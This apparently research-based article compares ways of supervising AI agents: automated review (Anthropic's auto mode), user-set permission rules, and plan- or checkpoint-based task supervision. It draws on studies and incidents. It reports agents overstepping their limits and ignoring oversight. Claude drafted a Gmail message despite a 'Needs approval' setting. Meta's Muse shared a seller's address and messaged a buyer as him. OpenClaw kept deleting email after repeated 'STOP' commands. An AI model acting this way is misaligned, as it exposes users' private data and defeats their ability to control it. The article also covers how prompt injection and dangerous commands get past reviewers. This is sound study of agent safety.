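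Trajectory tested the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them. The test also left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension. The zero comes from 72 scenarios run ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would provide.

### What a command's text leaves out

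Independent researchers have reported less favorable results. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks where carrying out the request in the obvious way, or following an instruction hidden in a file, leads to harm. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 19.7% with no approval gate to 14.8% with auto mode. The share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44%, partly because the agent refused or stopped to ask more often.

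The experiments used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they test the design of auto mode rather than the models Anthropic runs in it. The runs without approval also used a simpler program than Claude Code, which may account for some of the difference.

They say the misses occur because a reviewer reads the text of a command, while the harm may lie in a program that the command starts. In one task, a user gave the exact command to run for a database update. The command updated the database but also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the action matched the request word for word.

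Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, examines what changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, using the same models, harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8% to 10%. On a second set of 102 tasks, where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Trying an action first is a promising way to improve automated review, but it only works if software can undo the action, which rules out actions like sending an email.

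*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and Zhang, 2026) offers some support for asking the user. The study measured how often four coding products went beyond the request on harmless tasks. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

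### From opt-in to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in preview for its Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At the time, the company recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. By 10 July, all Claude Code users could turn it on.

Auto mode became the default on the main individual and team plans in August, and by 12 November *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan. Automated scripts still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. Claude Science, a separate Anthropic product, has had auto mode on by default since 21 October wherever the mode is available, according to Anthropic (2026).

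On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* still described it as "rolling out as the default" on those plans and on Ultra. Enterprise plans still started in manual mode, except in the Cowork side panel of the Chrome browser. People who had last chosen manual mode kept it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which include entries up to 12 November, don't mention the switch.

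The rollout matters for connected accounts because these apps do more than write code. In July, Anthropic let Claude send email and manage calendars through Microsoft 365, once an organisation's administrators allow it. By August, users could also let Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without their confirmation. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) lists the feature as a possible hazard and reports no incident.

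What auto mode does with such a tool depends on the permission the user has set for it.

| Permission for the tool | In manual mode | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the service marks the tool as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the reviewer flags it |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses |

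Under auto mode, "Needs approval" no longer means that the user will see a prompt. Suppose the lamp seller had chosen that setting for the tool that sends messages. A message containing the seller's home address would wait for approval in manual mode, but in auto mode it would go out unless the reviewer blocked it. If the seller had once clicked "Always allow" for the tool, the reviewer wouldn't check the message. The seller would need "Always ask" to be sure of a prompt, and Anthropic was still rolling that option out in late November.

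Anthropic says it used its Claude Code findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products. But it says the data in its announcement are specific to Claude Code, so they don't include an error rate for emails or calendar changes.

### The remaining misses

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied the day after the announcement that 11% still get through. He agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He worries more about prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved it.

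A miss rate of 11% can add up when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 90% of the time. The real figures should be lower because similar attempts will usually get similar verdicts. The calculation still shows why auto mode stops after repeated blocks, and why a limit of three in a row protects the user much better than a limit of twenty in total.

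Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode. For other work, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends manual approval when a task involves sensitive accounts or when a mistake would be hard to undo, "like sending messages or making purchases". It also states that users remain responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf.

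This is close to the case for asking before consequential actions. The main difference is that Anthropic's default relies on the user to realise beforehand that a task is risky and change the mode, whereas a product that always asks before sending a message does not. The lamp seller might think of answering a buyer as a trivial job and never consider changing the mode.

Some of Anthropic's customers have restored human approval for particular actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, dislikes having Claude communicate with other people for him, so he set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, a choice he had to make only once.

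Willison wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that even an action the reviewer wrongly allowed could do little damage.

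## The case for rules set in advance

People who favour rules set in advance want users to decide once what an agent may do, and software to apply that decision consistently. The rules should cover actions anyone can recognise: spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. Most people have a view on whether an agent may read their bank statements, and they can give it before the agent starts, when no task is waiting on their answer.

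A firm rule scores well in the formula for when a prompt is worth the interruption. If the user has ruled out a kind of action, software blocks every instance it recognises, so d is close to 1 and doesn't fall as the day goes on. The interruption, c, is zero. However, a rule against spending also blocks purchases the user would have wanted.

A rule set in advance, like a confirmation prompt, has to be implemented in software outside the agent's model, because a model can fail to follow an instruction it receives only as text. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

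### How a choice becomes an enforced rule

Companies already set some rules for all their users. A company might stop its agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule would block a customer who books through a small specialist agency, and it wouldn't protect one who never wants to share a passport number. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) use this example to argue that individual users need their own rules. They surveyed 21 proposed systems that provide such rules, most of them from research papers, and tried out five commercial agents.

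The user first has to express the rule. Commercial agents mostly offer a short menu, such as "always", "once" and "never". Six of the 21 proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, and one, AgentSpec, lets them write program code. Five have an AI model predict the rule from the request and its context instead of asking the user for one.

The system then has to turn the user's choice into a rule that a program can apply. A menu choice needs little translation, but a written instruction has to be interpreted, usually by an AI model, which may get it wrong. If the lamp seller writes "don't give my details to strangers", the model has to decide whether a buyer is still a stranger after ten messages, and whether a postcode counts as details.

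Finally, the proposals differ in how they enforce their rules. In 12 of the 21, ordinary code or the user decides whether an action breaks the rule. Most of the others leave at least part of that decision to an AI model, or to code that a model has written, which brings back the uncertain judgement that the rule was supposed to remove.

Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposals for three qualities: little effort for the user, a precise formal definition of the rule, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. Each quality appears in more than half of the proposals, but none fully combines all three. Nobody had proved that the enforcing code in any of these systems works as intended. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The survey compares designs, so it doesn't measure how much harm any of them would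 prevent in use.

### Settings that didn't do what they seemed to

To test the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner opened new accounts, granted a few permissions and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. Then they withdrew the permissions and tried again. They did most of this in late May and early June 2026, and some of the products have changed since.

Researchers found that Claude created a Gmail draft without asking, even though its permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the tool call was labelled as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log is much stronger, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

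An unsent draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for an email. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not get one. The "Always ask" setting that Anthropic was rolling out in November should give users that option.

The researchers found no way to revoke access within the app once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without that access, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened.

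ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking for approval. Permission rules do little to protect an inbox if the agent can reach it by a route they don't cover.

A company could fix all of these faults in particular products without giving up on rules. The researchers couldn't see inside the products, so they had to infer how each one enforced its settings. A problem that is harder to fix appears when the rules work and people have to choose them.

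### A test of people's own rules

Ting Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. Each session took about 11 minutes, and participants received $10.

The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for.

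Yan compared three ways of approving these actions. One group approved or refused each action. For the automated group, an AI model had decided before the study to let eight actions through and refer ten to the participant. The last group set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each rule, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never", and no option was preselected. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt.

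| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules in advance blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Participants let nearly all the necessary actions through in every design. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with deciding on each action, but the total time saved was small enough to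 be due to chance.

The automated group's result is weak evidence about products like auto mode, because the model in Yan's study couldn't block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, who allowed nearly half of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

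### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 participants mostly declined to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions by the assistant, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to a prompt, where participants approved 133 and refused 66. In all, 97 of the 245 were blocked, and participants had explicitly approved nearly 90% of those that got through.

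People with their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were shown. The rate was 40.3% among people who approved every action and 46.1% in the automated group. The difference appeared for all seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved under automated review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
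| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private data weren't prompted about it, so those who were prompted were probably more willing to say yes. But that can't explain the overall result. Even with every "never" counted as a refusal, 60% of overreach went through in the rules group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action.

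Approval fatigue doesn't explain it either, since people with their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already done the careful part. Yan's data can't show whether this is the reason, because participants weren't asked why they approved each action.

The private-data rule is the clearest missed opportunity. None of the day's tasks required private data, so "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without hindering any of them. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". But participants couldn't know in advance that no task would need private data, and someone who expects to want help with a budget next month has a decent reason not to rule out access to bank records permanently.

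For the other categories, a firm "always" or "never" rule would sometimes have been wrong. "Never spend money" would have stopped the agent from paying for the ride to the airport, and "always" would have let it pay for the lounge pass. Participants set few firm rules, but their "never" rules still blocked 11 necessary actions.

An "ask" rule looks cautious on the settings page, but it leaves the decision to the moment when the prompt appears. Yan concludes that it is therefore not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later presented a participant with an action they had answered "never" to, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons. Participants reported feeling about equally in control in all three designs, so a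 user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a design protects them.

### How far to trust the result

The study has one author. No real money left an account and no real messages went out, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. The study also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether users would tighten their rules after a bad experience.

Assignment to the groups was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan sent all new participants to the rules group to increase its size, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way. Among the randomly assigned participants, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. This supports the direction of the result, but the comparison includes only 16 people with rules.

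It is also doubtful that all seven actions were unwanted. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and someone about to fly might want $12 insurance. Without the airport call, the approval rates are still 61% in the rules group and 32% among people who approved everything, so the gap doesn't depend on that call. But a person who accepts the offer of a lounge pass may simply want it. The blocking rate measures how often people held the assistant to the original request, not how often they avoided harm.

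Yan predicted that outcomes in the rules group would match members' earlier preferences better than outcomes under automated review. The match was instead about three points worse, a difference small enough to be chance. If the extra approvals reflected what people wanted, one might expect a better match.

A defender of rules can fairly object that the experiment tested four very broad ones. Most participants did not use the part of the system meant to protect them, and choosing "never" blocked everything it covered. But a company choosing a default has to plan for what people will actually select, and 81% of participants' selections postponed the decision.

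### Recognising what a rule covers

Even a rule that an agent must never take certain actions depends on software that can identify those actions. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses an AI model to sort each tool by its consequences, based on the tool's name, its description and the kinds of input it accepts. If several of the user's rules apply, the program follows the strictest one, and if the model's classification is uncertain, it prompts the user.

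Three people labelled 120 tools by hand for comparison. On the 100 that Yan hadn't used to adjust the model's instructions, the model's labels matched theirs 90% of the time for a tool's main action and 69% for its full set of actions. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action across the tools. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

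Yan chose many of these tools because they were ambiguous or dangerous, so ordinary ones should be easier to sort. But none of them had a deliberately misleading description, which an attacker could easily write. Yan judges the program too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. The program's errors didn't affect the experiment because Yan had checked the category of every action in it by hand.

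The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. When it sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels from one run to the next. The program stores the first label each tool receives, which keeps a rule's effect stable but also preserves any mistake.

A more basic problem is that the program labels each tool without checking the details of individual calls, so the reply "yes, still available" gets the same label as an invitation to the seller's home.

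### What "Allow Always" allowed

The Toronto sale went wrong at a similar point. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, was selling a small keyboard and let Muse manage his Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. He gave it his building's address as a pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes.

Robb took this as permission to answer questions about the keyboard, not to accept an offer or arrange a visit, but the setting treated all of these as messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he said he had learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing his address.

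*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from Muse's own report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then wrote to the buyer as Robb, apologising and suggesting that they rearrange. Robb responded by forbidding Muse to accept any more pickups unless he had confirmed them.

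The Guardian said in a September headline that Muse gave out the address "without permission". Michael and Roesner cite the report, by Johana Bhuiyan, as an example of the dangers agents pose. The newspaper reviewed messages from the exchange, according to EconoTimes. The dispute came to be about whether Muse had permission.

David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, responded on X before Meta had finished reviewing the case. He wrote that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned" that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton later said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

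Both men can be right. Robb had permitted the messages, and nobody had asked him about the visit. Sentinel, the separate program that checks Muse's actions, presumably found a valid permission and let the messages through. Robb is the source for the account of the template, and EconoTimes is a small outlet, but Meta's finding fits the account well. If it is right, the software applied the rule as written, and the rule allowed much more than the person who chose it believed.

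Users' misunderstandings are a serious problem for the view that rules should be enforced the same way every time. Consistent software repeats a misunderstanding as reliably as a sensible decision, and a standing permission removes the later prompts at which the user might have noticed the mistake.

### Broad rules written by programmers

Robb was trying out a new consumer product. People who use Claude Code from the command line should understand better what their rules allow, but they also write very broad ones.

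According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users in June 2026 had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule for running programs in a language such as Python or JavaScript. A rule for Python is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or start other programs.

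Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users have such a rule. Either way, very broad rules are common among people who know how to write narrower ones.

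They probably did this because they wanted the prompts to stop. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had ever either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A rule written in annoyance halfway through a job is not the calm decision that the case for advance rules depends on. Anthropic is promoting automated review as the alternative, and its figures count rules, not any damage that resulted from them.

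Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Employers may be better placed to write rules than someone in the middle of a task. Anthropic lets organisations add "hard deny" rules to auto mode for actions that its reviewer should refuse even when an employee asks for them. The employee then has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These rules are set in advance, but an AI model applies them instead of fixed code. Garner Health moved further from fixed code when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and stopped depending on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

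### Making rules narrower

Supporters of advance rules can answer that all this is an argument against broad rules. A narrow scope would have helped Robb most. He could have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard while requiring a prompt for any price, place or time. Enforcing that rule in full would usually take an AI model, but ordinary code could enforce part of it. A program could hold any outgoing message that contains the seller's street name. It would miss a description such as "the flats opposite the station", but it should have caught a template with the address written out.

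Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on what a user has already approved. After several approved messages to the same colleague, it might offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. One-time exceptions would let users keep a strict rule and still handle unusual cases. Yan also wants the settings page to show examples of what each choice would cover. Robb might have answered differently if he had seen such a preview with the address template in it.

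Spending caps limit the damage without anyone having to judge a purchase, but they are a poor way to separate wanted purchases from unwanted ones. In Yan's simulated day, the ride the user needed cost $35, while the unrequested insurance and lounge pass cost $12 and $25. Any limit per purchase that allows the ride also allows both extras. A daily budget of $40 would stop the extras if the assistant booked the ride first. But in one of the two orders Yan used, the insurance came before the ride, and buying it would have left too little in the budget for the ride to the airport.

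Muse pays with single-use card numbers, which are another narrow permission. Link, the payment service that issues them, also covers lost or damaged items and offers free returns, according to Gear Live (2026). These protections reduce the user's loss when a mistaken spending rule leads to a bad purchase.

Expiry dates deal with permissions that people forget, such as the file access that old Cowork sessions kept. Muse already lets users grant a permission for a set period. An expiry date wouldn't have helped Robb, who handed over his listings for a day, because a stranger came to his building that evening.

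Users also need to be able to withdraw a permission, but doing so only limits what the agent does afterward. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all the card's past transactions in less than a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Denying access from the start therefore protects private data far better than revoking it later.

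For actions that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to reverse the action. This gives the user some control without a prompt. It works much better for moving an email to the bin than for sending one.

All of these refinements require more work from the user than making four menu choices, which most of Yan's participants already preferred to put off. Yan leaves to future studies whether people would commit more readily to narrow rules. Software that suggested the rules would save effort, but it would learn from what people approve, and in this experiment they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw under their own "ask" rules.

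## The case for supervising the task instead of each action

People who favour supervising the whole task think a single tool call is often the wrong thing to ask a user about. The lamp seller wants to know whether the sale is going as intended, and can judge that better from a plan or the conversation so far than from one message at a time. On this view, the user agrees a plan at the start, checks the work at a few sensible points and can interrupt at any time. Afterwards, the user has a record of what the agent did and a way to undo it.

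A plan also avoids a problem with standing rules. Yan's participants had to choose rules for actions they hadn't yet seen, and they mostly put off the decision. A plan covers one task that the user has just asked for, so the user has something concrete to accept or change.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature for tasks that would otherwise need dozens of approval prompts. Claude lists its intended steps before it does anything. The user can edit the list, approve it as a whole, and still step in while Claude works. Anthropic finds that users tend to care most about judging the overall strategy.

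In the formula for when a prompt is worthwhile, supervision lowers c because it interrupts the user less often. It may also raise d, because the user sees each action in context. But it can shrink L, the loss that the user avoids by stepping in. A user who interrupts a mass deletion has already lost whatever the agent deleted first, whereas refusing the deletion at a prompt would have prevented any loss.

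### How people supervise Claude Code

The main evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, it could see only separate tool calls, and it randomly sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data, for example by how complex a task was or whether a person was involved. Privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

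People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells the agent and mandatory approvals would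 make it slower to use.

Claude also stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A separate sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns gives the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
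| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

An agent that asks the right question saves its user from having to watch for the problem, but this works only if the agent notices that it is unsure. An overeager agent may not ask before using credentials it has found, and a hijacked one may have instructions not to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

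Claude judged only 0.8% of actions on the API to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports supervising the task, because a user can repair most of what goes wrong. But the chance of an irreversible action is higher over a whole task. If such actions were spread evenly, a task of 50 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one. The actual chance varies by task because they aren't spread evenly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and because the sample consists of single calls, tasks with many small file edits weigh heavily in it. The share can be higher in other tasks. In the lamp sale, for example, two of the four steps send a message.

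### What more interruptions can show

Anthropic takes the rise from 5% to 9% as a sign of active monitoring. The rise could also happen without anyone paying closer attention, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while users who have turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting.

The change of mode could explain the entire rise in interruptions only if the two modes had very different interruption rates. For example, suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when everything runs automatically, regardless of experience. A group using full auto-approve 20% of the time would then interrupt 5% of turns, and a group using it 40% of the time would interrupt 9%. The real difference is probably smaller, in which case the change of mode explains only some of the rise, but Anthropic doesn't report interruption rates separately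 for the two modes.

The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start, since they used the agent so heavily. The figures on experience cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, which pushed beginners towards approving actions when prompted.

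Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this decline and the higher rate of interruptions among experienced customers as good news. Both readings could be right, since interventions per session and interruptions per turn are different measures. But if either a rise or a fall can count as good news, these measures are weak evidence of the quality of supervision.

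Judging that requires knowing which turns needed stopping. If five turns in 100 go badly wrong, a user who interrupts nine could have caught all five or none. The most common reasons in the table are little help here. Correcting Claude on a technical point may prevent damage or only save time, and someone who interrupts because they have had enough help isn't trying to prevent harm.

### What rejected plans can show

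Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people look harder at plans, which seems likely, since users would have to read at least some of the plans to reject that many.

We can't conclude from the 3% rejection rate that people ignore single prompts. If two commands in every 100 are bad, a careful user who refuses both and one harmless command has the same rejection rate as a careless user who refuses three harmless commands and approves both bad ones. Only a test with commands known to be bad can distinguish these users. Anthropic ran one for prompts, and most testers approved the dangerous command, but its announcement reports no such test for plans.

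A rejected plan doesn't show that the user would spot a dangerous step in a long one, because a programmer may send back a safe plan just to add a feature. People who ask for a plan have also usually decided beforehand that the task deserves some thought.

Even a user who reads every line can judge only what the plan contains. "Answer the buyer, agree a price, arrange collection" is a sensible plan for selling a lamp. It doesn't include giving out a home address, and the agent may not know it will do that until the buyer asks. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often run into things their plans didn't cover. Someone therefore has to look at the work again before the agent finishes.

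### Where to put the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should pause and show its progress. They began by watching eight people supervise three real agents on tasks such as booking travel, filling a shopping basket and editing an image. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking.

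When the result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and read forward until they found the first bad step. They told the agent what to fix and waited while it redid the work from there. The model turns this routine into a sum of times. Let i be the last step the user has confirmed and j the step after which the next check comes. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

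T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j, and

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Time to confirm the work at step j |
| P | Chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right |
| Q(m) | Chance that the first mistake is at step m |
| D | Time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m |
| F | Time to tell the agent how to fix step m |
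| R | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(k) | Expected time still needed once step k is confirmed, with later checks in the best places |

P is the product of the individual steps' success probabilities. Q(m) is the probability that every step before m succeeds and step m fails. The program picks the j that makes T(i, j) smallest. It works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, so it has already computed V(j) when it needs it.

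As a smaller example, suppose an agent adds items to a shopping basket in eight steps, each of which takes 20 seconds to redo. The user takes 10 seconds to do a check and, when looking for a mistake, 5 seconds to inspect each step. Assume the agent makes at most one mistake, which is equally likely at any step, and fixes it properly once told. The calculation leaves out the time spent explaining the fix, which is the same under either plan.

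With a check only at the end, a mistake takes 112.5 seconds to find and fix on average: 22.5 to find it and 90 to redo the work. With another check after step four, the user never has to search or redo more than four steps, and the average falls to 62.5 seconds. The extra check takes 10 seconds and saves 50 when there is a mistake, so it saves time overall if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If each step is right 87.5% of the time, about 66% of runs contain a mistake, and the user should check halfway. At 98% accuracy per step, that falls to 15%, so the user should wait until the end.

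The full model behaves the same way. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed checks after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. At 99%, it kept only the final check. When reliability varied between steps, it put more checks among the less reliable ones.

### Checking along the way or only at the end

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes, and each mistake came at the same point under both methods. Each person also did one run without a mistake, so that they wouldn't always expect one.

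The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Time fell by 17.4% in shopping, 15.6% in Overcooked and 7.5% in image editing. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

Almost all the gain came from early mistakes, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Similarly, in the small example, the halfway check saves 70 seconds if the mistake is in the first four steps and only 10 if it is in the last four.

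The test favored intermediate checks because participants encountered a mistake in six of their seven runs. At the per-step success rates the researchers gave the model, 87.5% to 93%, about a third of runs should have had no mistakes. More reliable agents would make even fewer mistakes for the checks to catch.

Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the average completion time, and the model counts all of it as the user's time. That fits a participant in a 15-minute session with nothing else to do. Someone who starts a task and leaves to cook dinner would weigh a halfway check differently, because they have to come back for it and the agent sits idle until they do.

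For connected accounts, the bigger problem is that the model measures only time and assumes the agent can redo a bad step. The agent carries out a step before showing it to the user, which works if it has put the wrong item in a basket. But if it has emailed the wrong person, the user can't repair the mistake, even if they find it in five seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and list rescheduling fees, misdirected emails and permanent deletions among the consequences their model leaves out.

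### The agent that kept deleting email

The main objection to relying on supervision is that a user may be watching the agent and still be unable to stop it. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yan used her case to show why an instruction in words is not an enforced rule.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had tried it on a small test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks. She then used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X quoted in Willison (2026).

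The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue believes her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent began trashing old messages in bulk, hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue noticed while it was happening. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

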